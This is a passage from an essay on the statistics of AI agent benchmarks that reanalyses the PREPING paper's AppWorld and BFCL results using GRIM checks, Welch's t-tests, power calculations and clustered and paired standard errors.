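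PREPING's 83.7 ± 0.3 on Test-Normal TGC is nearly as extreme. The mean corresponds to 422 successes in 504 attempts. Since 422 is not divisible by three, the closest the three runs can come to a tie is 140, 141 and 141, which is the split the printed deviation implies. Luck explains this small spread better than a method almost free of noise does, because the agent without memory, which has one less source of noise, varied by 1.7 points on the same tasks. The printed deviation is therefore not good evidence that the long-run average lies within a point of 83.7.

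Even a rough standard deviation lets readers of a benchmark table run the tests below, which they can't do with only a mean. Downey (2024), in *Which Standard Deviation?*, suggests that one probably shouldn't compute a standard deviation from fewer than ten values, but that goes a little far for benchmark tables.

### Two formulas for the standard deviation

With so few runs, the choice between dividing by n and by n − 1 also matters. The right divisor here is n − 1, because the three scores lie closer to their own mean than to the unknown long-run average. The Python library NumPy divides by n unless the user sets an option, so the smaller figure can easily end up in a paper. According to NumPy's documentation, even the n − 1 version underestimates the true standard deviation somewhat on average.

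We already know from Base's SGC that Choi and colleagues divided by n, and other entries support this. Base's TGC of 69.6 ± 1.7 means 351 successes in 504 attempts. Run totals of 115, 115 and 121 give a standard deviation of 1.68 if we divide by n, as do 113, 119 and 119. If we divide by n − 1, no run totals that add up to 351 give 1.7, and the nearest possible values are 1.6 and 1.8. On the basic category of BFCL v3, which has 200 tasks, PREPING's 65.2 ± 0.5 fits run totals of 129, 131 and 131 if we divide by n, but no run totals fit if we divide by n − 1.

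So a reader can get a 95 percent interval from this table by multiplying the printed deviation by 4.303/√2, or about 3.04, and going that far on either side of the mean. For PREPING's AppWorld average of 70.2 ± 1.7, the interval runs from 65.0 to 75.4. For Random Exploration's SGC on Test-Normal, 52.4 ± 10.5, it runs from 20 to 84, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative. The chance that a printed deviation is less than half the true value also rises, from 22 to 31 percent, so we would expect about eleven of the 35 deviations in the AppWorld table to be that far off.

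### Checking how many runs lie behind a score

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. An average of whole numbers can only take certain values. The mean of 20 whole-number ratings, for example, must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 indicates a mistake. *GRIMMER*, from the scrutiny package for the statistical language R, extends the check to standard deviations, much like the comparison of formulas above.

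GRIM can also show how many runs a benchmark table averages. On Test-Normal, the TGC of a single run must be a whole number of tasks out of 168. The mean of three runs is a whole number out of 504, and only about a third of those values are also possible for a single run. PREPING's 83.7 cannot come from a single run, because 140 tasks would give 83.3 and 141 would give 83.9.

Choi and colleagues also tested four of the methods with three other language models and printed the results without a ±. These are the TGC scores, with the number of tasks each one implies:

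| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.4 (88) | 28.0 (47) | 58.3 (98) |
| PREPING | 57.7 (97) | 36.9 (62) | 67.3 (113) |
| ACE-Offline | 56.0 (94) | 36.3 (61) | 69.6 (117) |
| ACE-Online | 52.4 (88) | 31.5 (53) | 66.1 (111) |

All twelve scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks. If they were three-run means, the chance of that would be about 1 in 530,000. The twelve SGC scores also correspond to whole numbers of scenarios. The team almost certainly either ran each combination once or reported one run out of several. GRIM cannot distinguish between these two cases.

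Single runs support weaker conclusions. With GPT-5.1, PREPING solved nine more tasks than Base, the agent without memory, a gap of 5.3 points. Base's spread with DeepSeek-V3.2 suggests that a run's TGC has a true standard deviation of about 2 points. If so, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the 5.3-point gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is stronger across all three models, where PREPING's gains over Base were 5.3, 8.9 and 9.0 points. Treated as three observations, these gains have a mean of 7.7 and a 95 percent interval from about 2.5 to 13, so the benefit seems to extend beyond one model. PREPING's differences from ACE-Offline were +1.7, +0.6 and −2.3 points, which average zero.

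A correct score can fail the GRIM test because of rounding. ACE-Offline's SGC of 69.1 on Test-Normal matches no whole number out of 168, since 116 gives 69.0 and 117 gives 69.6. But three runs with 37, 38 and 41 completed scenarios give 69.1 ± 3.0 if each score is rounded to one decimal before averaging. The same rounding could explain its 50.3 on Test-Challenge.

### Why overlapping bars are not a test

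Many readers compare two scores by checking whether their ± ranges overlap, but scores can differ by chance even when the ranges don't. On AppWorld, PREPING's range is 68.5 to 71.9 and ACE-Offline's is 67.2 to 68.4, yet a gap this large could easily be chance, according to the proper test worked out below.

Readers can also dismiss a well-supported difference because the ranges overlap. Suppose two methods average 70 and 73, each with a standard deviation of 2, so their ranges overlap. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, and the 3-point gap is nearly five times that. A standard deviation doesn't shrink with more runs, so whether the ranges overlap has little to do with the strength of the evidence.

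*Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives two better rules of thumb for standard errors. A mean differs significantly from a fixed value if it is more than about two standard errors away, and two means differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart. Both rules assume at least ten measurements per mean. With three runs per mean, the thresholds rise to 4.3 and 3.9 standard errors.

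The standard tool for comparing two small sets of runs is Welch's t-test, which, unlike the original two-sample t-test, doesn't assume that both methods are equally noisy. It divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The degrees of freedom come from a second formula, in which v₁ and v₂ stand for the two terms under the root:

df = (v₁ + v₂)² / [v₁²/(n₁ − 1) + v₂²/(n₂ − 1)]

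With three runs of each method, df lies between 2 and 4 and is close to 2 when one method is much noisier than the other. The t distribution then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods had the same long-run average. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

A statistically significant result can still be wrong. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs in which the same program learned to control a simulated running robot. The learning curves of the two sets looked different, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031. When the team repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups, Welch's test found a significant difference slightly more often than the intended 5 percent for small groups, and the bootstrap did so about 10 percent of the time.

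The test also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this for their twelve sets of ten runs and found a significant departure in only one, though they note that the check has little power with ten runs. Their agents also did not build a memory. A method that usually builds a good playbook but occasionally builds a bad one would have two clusters of scores, and three runs could easily include none from the lower cluster.

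### Testing the PREPING averages

For PREPING and ACE-Offline, the paper reports standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.6. It calculated them by dividing by n rather than n − 1, so with three runs the squared standard errors are 1.7²/2 = 1.445 and 0.6²/2 = 0.18. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, √1.625 = 1.27. Dividing the 2.4-point difference by 1.27 gives t = 1.9. The difference is not significant, because with 2.5 degrees of freedom t would have to exceed about 3.6.

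The table repeats this for every method on AppWorld, and for the one task-informed method on BFCL v3.

| PREPING compared with | Difference | t | df | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +17.1 | 12.6 | 3.0 | 13 to 21 | 0.001 |
| Guided Exploration | +14.6 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 10 to 20 | 0.001 |
| Random Exploration | +15.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 6 to 25 | 0.02 |
| Direct Memory | +15.5 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2 to 29 | 0.04 |
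| ACE-Offline | +2.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | −2 to 7 | 0.17 |
| ACE-Online | −1.1 | −0.6 | 3.9 | −6 to 4 | 0.59 |
| ACE-Online, on BFCL v3 | +1.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 0.10 |

The results support the paper's main claim. PREPING's lead over an agent without memory is more than twelve times its standard error, and the low end of the interval is 13 points. The lead over Guided Exploration, the strongest of the other pre-task methods, is almost as well supported. The leads over Random Exploration and Direct Memory are just as large, but those methods' scores varied so much between runs that the evidence for these leads is weak.

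The three runs do not, however, show whether PREPING is better or worse than the task-informed methods. Choi and colleagues write that PREPING "exceeds ACE-Offline" on AppWorld. It did in these runs, but the data are also compatible with a long-run average 2 points below ACE-Offline's. They describe PREPING as close to ACE-Online, but the interval for the difference runs from 6 points worse to 4 points better. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal.

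On BFCL v3, the paper reports that PREPING "surpasses ACE-Online on average", with 53.1 ± 0.8 against 51.6 ± 0.5. This is the best supported of the three claims, and again the printed ranges don't overlap. But two equally good methods would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Even with the unrounded values most favourable to PREPING, p is still above 0.05.

None of these conclusions depends on whether the paper divided by n or n − 1. If it divided by n − 1, every t would be 22 percent larger, but the p-values for the three comparisons with ACE would still be above 0.05. Assuming that PREPING and the two ACE methods are equally noisy and pooling their deviations raises the degrees of freedom to 6, but PREPING's lead over ACE-Offline still has a p-value of about 0.17.

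The results on MCP-Universe are similar. PREPING's average of 37.5 ± 1.2 is significantly higher than the 32.1 ± 1.4 of the agent without memory (p ≈ 0.015). Its lead over Guided Exploration (34.6 ± 1.2, p ≈ 0.07) and its deficit against ACE-Online (41.2 ± 2.0, p ≈ 0.10) are not significant. It would be inconsistent to count the 1.5-point lead on BFCL v3 as a win and the 3.7-point deficit here as noise.

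The improvement from 71.3 to 76.3 when ACE-Online starts with PREPING's memory is harder to judge, because the paper reports no standard deviation for the combination. If the combination's scores varied as much as those of ACE-Online alone, the p-value would be about 0.07. A gain of 5 points would matter to anyone choosing between the two, but three runs are not quite enough to confirm it.

### How many runs a comparison needs

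Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs each method needs as

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²

where Δ is the true difference, 1.96 sets the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 the 80 percent power. The factor of 2 is there because both means are noisy. Their results for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiments are:

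| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. At the median noise level, a team needs nine runs of each method to detect an improvement of 2 points and 36 to detect one of 1 point.

When only a few runs are needed, the formula gives too low a number. It uses 1.96, the threshold for a known σ, but the threshold is higher when a team estimates σ from its own runs. For the entries that give a single run, a t-test is impossible because one run provides no standard deviation. With two runs of each method, the threshold is 4.303, and a 5-point difference at σ = 1.5 has only a 45 percent chance of reaching it, not 80. A third run raises the chance to about 86 percent. The error is small at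 nine runs, where the power for a 2-point difference is 76 percent, and a tenth run brings it to 80.

Solving the same calculation for Δ gives about 3.1σ as the smallest difference that three runs of each method can detect with 80 percent power. PREPING's and ACE-Online's AppWorld averages suggest a σ of 2 points or a little more, so three runs of each could reliably detect differences of 6 points or more between them. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 17 runs of each. The paper reports that building a memory with PREPING and testing it on all 585 tasks costs about $10, and that a full pass of ACE-Online costs about $29, so 17 runs of both would cost about $660. The cost could be far higher with the larger models many companies use.

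All of this depends on σ, which the team has to estimate from a few trial runs. Colas and colleagues give an example in which each algorithm needs 17 runs, but a team whose five trial runs underestimate σ by 40 percent, an unlucky but ordinary error, would run only 7. They recommend at least 20 trial runs, and more runs afterwards than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests ten trial runs. Few agent studies have ten runs in total, so teams may do better to assume a cautiously high σ based on similar published experiments.

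Colas and colleagues also give an example in which extra runs settled a question. They compared two versions of a learning algorithm, which averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs each. The p-value was 0.1, and they calculated that the test had a 51 percent chance of missing a real difference of that size. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

A team should choose Δ before it sees the results. Jarmak recommends setting it to the smallest improvement that would change a practical decision, such as whether to deploy the new version. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference is circular, because a smaller observed difference always yields lower power.

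### Picking the best run and testing many pairs

Every calculation so far assumes that researchers report all their runs. If they report only the best, the score rises without any improvement in the method. For normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85σ above the long-run average, and the best of ten is 1.54σ above it. With a σ of 2 points, choosing the best of three adds an average of 1.7 points, more than the gap between PREPING and ACE-Online. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym averaged 34.4 percent, but its best run reached 37.0. Colas and colleagues note that some researchers have averaged only their best runs.

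The same thing happens when a team tries ten prompts on the test set, once each, and keeps the best. Part of the winning prompt's lead is luck, so a new run of it will usually score lower. A small p-value from comparing single runs doesn't rule out luck. Jarmak cites experiments by Reimers and Gurevych in which a comparison of single runs from two identical systems was significant up to 26 percent of the time. The test correctly found that the two runs differed, but that doesn't show that one method is better than the other.

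Testing many pairs creates a similar problem even when the authors report everything. At a threshold of 0.05, each test of two equally good methods has a 5 percent chance of finding a significant difference. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, we would expect about one false positive per column. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's procedure is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

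PREPING's leads over Base and Guided Exploration remain significant when Holm's procedure is applied to the six AppWorld comparisons above. The procedure stops at Random Exploration, whose p-value of 0.02 exceeds the required 0.0125, so the lead over Direct Memory isn't significant either. It would still be unreasonable to conclude that a 15.5-point lead is probably luck, especially since Random Exploration and Direct Memory scored close to Base and Guided Exploration, which PREPING clearly beats. With two or three degrees of freedom, differences between noisy methods must be very large to reach significance. Two more runs of each method would probably settle whether these leads are real.

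Three runs can be enough to meet these requirements when the spread is small. *RealGuard* (2026), a study of models that screen requests to AI systems for harmful content, trained models of three sizes, three times each, and compared the accuracy score at each size with that of an earlier model. The gains were only 1.0 to 1.8 points, but the runs varied by less than 0.2 points, and the p-values were 0.0041, 0.0050 and 0.0062. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest by 3, giving 0.0123. The other two also become 0.0123 because a corrected p-value can't be lower than the one before it.

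That test treats the earlier model's score as fixed, although it came from a single training run. If the earlier model's score varied between training runs as much as the new model's did, each t would be half as large and the corrected p-values would rise to 0.048, still just below the threshold. Anyone who copies a baseline score from another paper also has to consider how much it would vary between runs.

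It also matters which comparisons the correction counts. *SciLENS* (2026), a study of agents that search scientific papers for evidence, averages five runs and applies Holm's correction across six benchmarks. It tests each pair of systems on every benchmark, but the correction it describes covers only the number of benchmarks, not the number of pairs. Five systems would make ten pairs on each benchmark, or 60 tests in all.

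## How the choice of tasks limits a result

The tests in the previous section treat the tasks as fixed. They estimate what a method would score if it attempted the same 585 AppWorld tasks repeatedly, and enough runs would determine that score almost exactly. But those tasks are only a sample of the requests a digital assistant might receive, and a different sample would give a different score. More runs can't reduce or even reveal this task noise, because every run uses the same tasks.

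Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A answers 50 correctly and model B answers 52. Each model repeats its own answers on every run, so B always wins and the standard deviation across runs is zero. But if the questions were drawn at random from a large pool, and each model would answer about half of the pool correctly, each model's number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 across different sets of 100 questions. B's two-question lead could therefore easily reverse on another set.

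### Task variance and run variance

The law of total variance splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts:

total variance = task variance + run variance

Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent solves task i in one attempt, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the law becomes

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The task variance measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. The run variance measures how unpredictable the agent is on a given task. Three agents that all average 70 percent can differ completely in this respect:

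| Chance of solving a task | Task variance | Run variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on seven tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on half the tasks, 50% on the other half | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

If a team runs N independent tasks K times each, the squared standard error of the average is

(task variance + run variance / K) / N

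So extra runs shrink only the run variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The task variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. By its formula, three runs per task cut the total variance by 44 percent, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Setting the temperature to 0, as Choi and colleagues did for solving tasks, does not solve this problem. In another of Miller's examples, doing so eliminates the run variance but triples the task variance, because the model always gets right a question it would otherwise have answered correctly 60 percent of the time. Wang observed something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from tasks at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

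For a single run, the standard error that covers both kinds of noise is √(p(1 − p)/n). These are the values for AppWorld at Base's scores, for now treating tasks as independent:

| Score | Number of units | Approximate value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Normal TGC | 168 tasks | 70% | 3.5 points |
| Test-Challenge TGC | 417 tasks | 57% | 2.4 points |
| Test-Normal SGC | 56 scenarios | 50% | 6.7 points |
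| Test-Challenge SGC | 139 scenarios | 37% | 4.1 points |

Base's spread over three runs gives a rough estimate of how much noise comes from the runs and how much from the choice of tasks. On Test-Normal TGC, correcting the printed deviation of 1.7 for the divisor gives a run noise of about 2.06 points. That leaves √(3.55² − 2.06²), or about 2.9 points, of task noise. Averaging three runs therefore lowers the standard error from 3.5 to 3.1 points, and averaging a thousand would lower it only to 2.9.

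Task noise is often larger on other agent benchmarks. *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, reports a score of 51.9 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of ±8.3 points from the choice of tasks. For single-app tasks, the interval is ±14.8 points.

### What Wang found across many models

Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. He found that when two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is, on most benchmarks, close to √(p(1 − p)/N), the standard error of a single model's score. It would be 1.4 times as large if the models answered independent samples of questions.

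He also found that run noise usually exceeds task noise in the difference between two models' scores. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the task noise cancels in the subtraction, while the run noise of the two models adds up. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the task part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part. Averaging several runs can therefore help a comparison much more than it helps a single score. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models near 50 percent must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging away the run noise as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

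Wang criticises papers that calculate error bars from run noise alone. He says the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, are incorrect for this reason. A small benchmark has to meet the usual statistical standard once agents solve some of its tasks and fail others, even if they can't solve the tasks by guessing. Wang makes an exception for extreme cases, since nobody would ask for a larger sample if a model settled an important open problem.

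Choi and colleagues label the ± figures in the PREPING table correctly, but the same criticism applies if a reader takes them as error bars for the method in general.

### When only these tasks matter

Task noise is irrelevant when a claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of specific open problems. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that the gap between two models on a benchmark's own tasks is a fixed quantity, which needs no hypothesis test. When agents' results vary between runs, the fixed quantity is the gap between their long-run scores, and a team still has to estimate those scores.

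*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) provides intervals that show how far an estimate from a limited number of runs may be from the score on the full benchmark. In a test on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 1,100 model outputs for each configuration, these intervals were narrower than those of a simple baseline in 15 of 16 cases. They are suitable for estimating the benchmark score but would be too narrow for estimating how well a model programs in general.

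The wording of a claim determines which kinds of noise it must allow for. "PREPING scored higher than Base on AppWorld's test tasks" requires an allowance only for run noise. "Self-practice helps agents use everyday apps" also requires an allowance for task noise, and even that isn't enough, because the formulas assume that the tasks were drawn at random from all the tasks of interest. AppWorld instead builds its tasks around nine simulated apps, so the calculated task noise is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty about performance on real requests.

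### Three variants are not three separate tasks

The standard errors above also assume that results on different tasks are independent, but an agent tends to either pass or fail all three variants of an AppWorld scenario. For example, *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an extension of the benchmark, includes the template "Buy me {color} shirt in {size} size on Amazon". An agent that can't filter Amazon's search results by size will probably fail every version of it.

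In the PREPING table, results on variants of the same scenario are correlated. Base solves 69.6 percent of the Test-Normal tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and independent, it would solve all three variants in 0.696³, or 34 percent, of the 56 scenarios, which is about 19. Its SGC is 49 percent, or about 28 scenarios.

Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. Let sᵢ be the score on task i and s̄ the average over all n tasks. The formula starts from the ordinary standard error (SE) and adds a term for every pair of different tasks in the same cluster, which here means the same scenario:

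clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum counts each pair in both orders. If an agent tends to score above or below its average on both tasks of a pair, the products are positive and the standard error grows. When all clusters have m tasks, and the correlation between two tasks in a cluster is ρ, the result is approximately

clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

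We can't calculate ρ exactly from two averages, but with a TGC of 69.6 and an SGC of 49.4, it must be between 0.20 and 0.52. It is 0.20 if Base solved at least one variant of every scenario, and 0.52 if Base never solved exactly one variant of a scenario. The 168 tasks therefore give about as much information as 80 to 120 independent ones, and the standard error for a single run on Test-Normal is between 4.2 and 5.1 points instead of 3.5.

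Clustering can matter even more on other benchmarks. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, the test was too small to reliably detect a gap of the published size. When he treated the 14 subjects as clusters, this was true of six pairs.

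Readers therefore need to know the number of clusters as well as the number of tasks. *ToolSearcher* (2026) gives both for one of its AppWorld tests, which has 147 tasks from 49 scenarios. Other agent benchmarks also use templates. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), "Send $50 to Alice" and "Send $200 to Bob" are two instances of one scenario. Scenarios that use the same app may also depend on each other, which clustering by scenario does not capture.

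Repeated attempts at one task form a cluster too. Base made 504 attempts in its three runs on Test-Normal. Treating them as 504 independent tasks would give a standard error of 2.0 points. That is too small because the scenarios imply 4 or 5 points for one run, and three runs barely reduce the task noise. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, found a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same task in a pilot study. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which repeated 15 tasks five times in each condition, reports that intervals calculated over attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower than those calculated over tasks.

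### Do small benchmarks need other formulas?

The usual 95 percent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for benchmarks with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many new benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of tasks. They simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. The shortfall was larger with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals had the same problem. If a model gets every question right, the usual interval has zero width, as it does when three runs tie.

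For a single score on independent tasks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is designed for percentages, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached the intended coverage in their small simulated benchmarks, while the usual interval and Miller's clustered version did not. They agree that the central limit theorem works when there is enough data but argue that nobody can say in advance how much is enough.

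Arawjo (2026) supports part of this case in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, where he also advises strongly against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, based on his simulations. For comparing two models on the same pass-or-fail questions, however, Bonett and Price's adjusted version of the usual interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues and ran much faster.

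For AppWorld, the choice between the usual interval and the Wilson interval matters mainly for very high and very low scores. The agent without memory that used GPT-OSS-120B completed 4 of the 56 Test-Normal scenarios, an SGC of 7.1 percent. The usual interval is 0.4 to 13.9 percent, and the Wilson interval is 2.8 to 17.0 percent. For an agent that completes 28 scenarios, the limits differ by less than half a point. The loss of coverage at 100 questions is equivalent to making the intervals about 10 percent too narrow, whereas ignoring how tasks are grouped into scenarios makes Base's interval 16 to 30 percent too narrow.

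### Comparing methods task by task

Two methods that attempt the same tasks face the same hard ones. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each task before averaging. The more the methods agree about which tasks are hard, the smaller the standard error:

paired SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

In the following invented example, two agents attempt six scenarios with three variants each. A 1 means the agent solved the task, and a 0 means it failed.

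| Scenario | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 | +3 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 | −1 |
| Total | 9 of 18 | 12 of 18 | +3 |

Memory raises the score from 50.0 to 66.7 percent, a gain of 16.7 points. The average gain is half a task per scenario, and the scenarios deviate from it by −0.5, 0.5, 2.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The squares of these deviations add up to 9.5. Dividing the square root of this sum by the number of tasks gives Miller's standard error for paired and clustered data, √9.5/18, or 17.1 points.

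| Standard error of the difference | Each task on its own | Scenarios kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 16.2 | 23.2 |
| Paired | 11.8 | 17.1 |

Pairing reduces the standard error by about a quarter, while keeping the scenarios together raises it by almost half. The increase comes mostly from scenario 3, where one new piece of knowledge could explain three extra successes.

A clustered bootstrap reaches a similar answer without the formula:

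1. Draw six scenarios at random from the table, with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each scenario drawn, keep all three variants and the results of both agents.
3. Calculate the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

Six scenarios give only 46,656 equally likely draws, so we can list them all. The interval runs from −11 to 56 points, and the agent without memory wins in 13 percent of the draws. Six scenarios are far too few for a real analysis. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. *AstronOS* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from two templates and presents its bootstrap intervals only as descriptions of those tasks.

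On real benchmarks, pairing can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test typically needs 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a study of coding agents, combines pairing with repeated runs. It compares each modified agent with the average of five runs of the original agent on the same 100 tasks, then resamples the tasks 10,000 times. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) presents a single statistical model for tables with more than two methods, which gives Miller's results when there are only two methods.

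Miller also provides a formula for the smallest difference a paired test can detect with 80 percent power. The table applies it to AppWorld's two test sets, assuming that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two methods' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. (Miller's own example uses 1/9 for the task variance of the difference, but these assumptions give 1/12.)

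| Runs of each method | 168 tasks | 417 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Unlimited | 6.2 | 4.0 |

Clustering would make all of these larger. Showing that one method generally beats another by 2 points therefore takes more tasks than either set contains, unless the two methods succeed and fail on the same tasks much more often.

PREPING's main result still holds: its TGC is 14.1 points above Base on Test-Normal and 15.5 above on Test-Challenge. Even if we count only one run of each method, assume the strongest clustering the table allows, and ignore pairing, the standard errors are about 6.5 and 4.8 points, so the leads are 2.2 and 3.2 standard errors. The leads over ACE-Offline are only 1.0 and 3.2 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard errors for single runs would be about 2.9 and 2.2 points even without clustering, so neither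 lead is convincing evidence that PREPING would beat ACE-Offline on other tasks.

### Measuring run noise from per-task results

Results for individual tasks also give a much better estimate of run noise. The usual method calculates the variance of the few runs' average scores. The alternative method calculates the variance between attempts at each task, averages these variances over the tasks, and divides by the number of tasks. If attempts at different tasks are independent, both methods estimate the same quantity.

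Wang compared estimates of run variance from run averages and from per-task results in a simulation with 100 tasks, five runs and a 50 percent chance of success on every attempt. The estimates from run averages had about 500 times the variance of those from per-task results. The typical error in this example was about 70 percent with run averages and 3 percent with per-task results. Five run averages provide four independent deviations, whereas five attempts at each of 100 tasks provide 400.

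With three runs, the calculation is especially simple. A task that the agent solves every time or never contributes nothing, and any other task contributes a variance of 1/3. If F tasks have mixed results, the standard deviation of a run's score is

100 × √(F/3) / N points

On Test-Normal, 36 tasks with mixed results would imply a run noise of 2.1 points, about what Base's spread suggests. Anyone with the results for each attempt could count these tasks directly instead of relying on three averages.

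This shortcut fails when something shifts many tasks together. Wang notes that it works for random choices made separately on each question but not for the random choices in training a model, which affect every answer. A memory that the agent builds once and uses for the whole test causes the same problem. Suppose half of all memories contain a certain piece of advice, and 20 of 168 tasks succeed with it and fail without it. The score then has a standard deviation of 10 tasks, or 6.0 points. The per-task method gives only 1.3 points because it treats the 20 tasks as separate coin tosses.

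For Base, per-task results from three runs would be enough to measure run noise well. For PREPING and the other methods that build a memory before the test, these results would measure only the noise that affects each task separately. Measuring construction noise still requires building several memories. Noise is even harder to measure for ACE-Online, because its playbook changes during the test and an early result can affect every later task.

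### The case for releasing per-task results

Readers cannot use the published averages to make a paired comparison, calculate an exact clustered standard error or count the tasks with mixed results. All three would be easy with a file that gives the task, scenario, method, run and verdict for each attempt. For the AppWorld table, the file would hold 12,285 verdicts, from seven methods run three times on 585 tasks. Other researchers could also use it to compare a new method with PREPING task by task without paying to rerun PREPING, as long as they used the same model and settings.

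Some of this data already exists for AppWorld. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page has a table of passes and failures for eight agents on 521 tasks, which the lab extracted from result files on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Wang's study also depended on other teams' results for individual questions. He recommends that leaderboards publish these results, ideally with several attempts per question so that others can separate task noise from run noise.

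## Reading Normal and Challenge results and their average

Until authors release per-task results, readers have to rely on summary columns, usually most prominently the overall average. In the PREPING table, this is the plain mean of four scores, TGC and SGC on each of the two test sets. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ACE, uses the same average. Other papers use different ones. *MemSkill* (2026), for example, averages the pass rates on the two test sets and leaves out SGC.

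### What each task contributes

Test-Normal has 168 tasks and Test-Challenge has 417, but each set makes up half of the average. A Normal task therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as a Challenge task. Each task also counts twice, on its own in TGC and together with its two sibling variants in SGC.

| One more solved task | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
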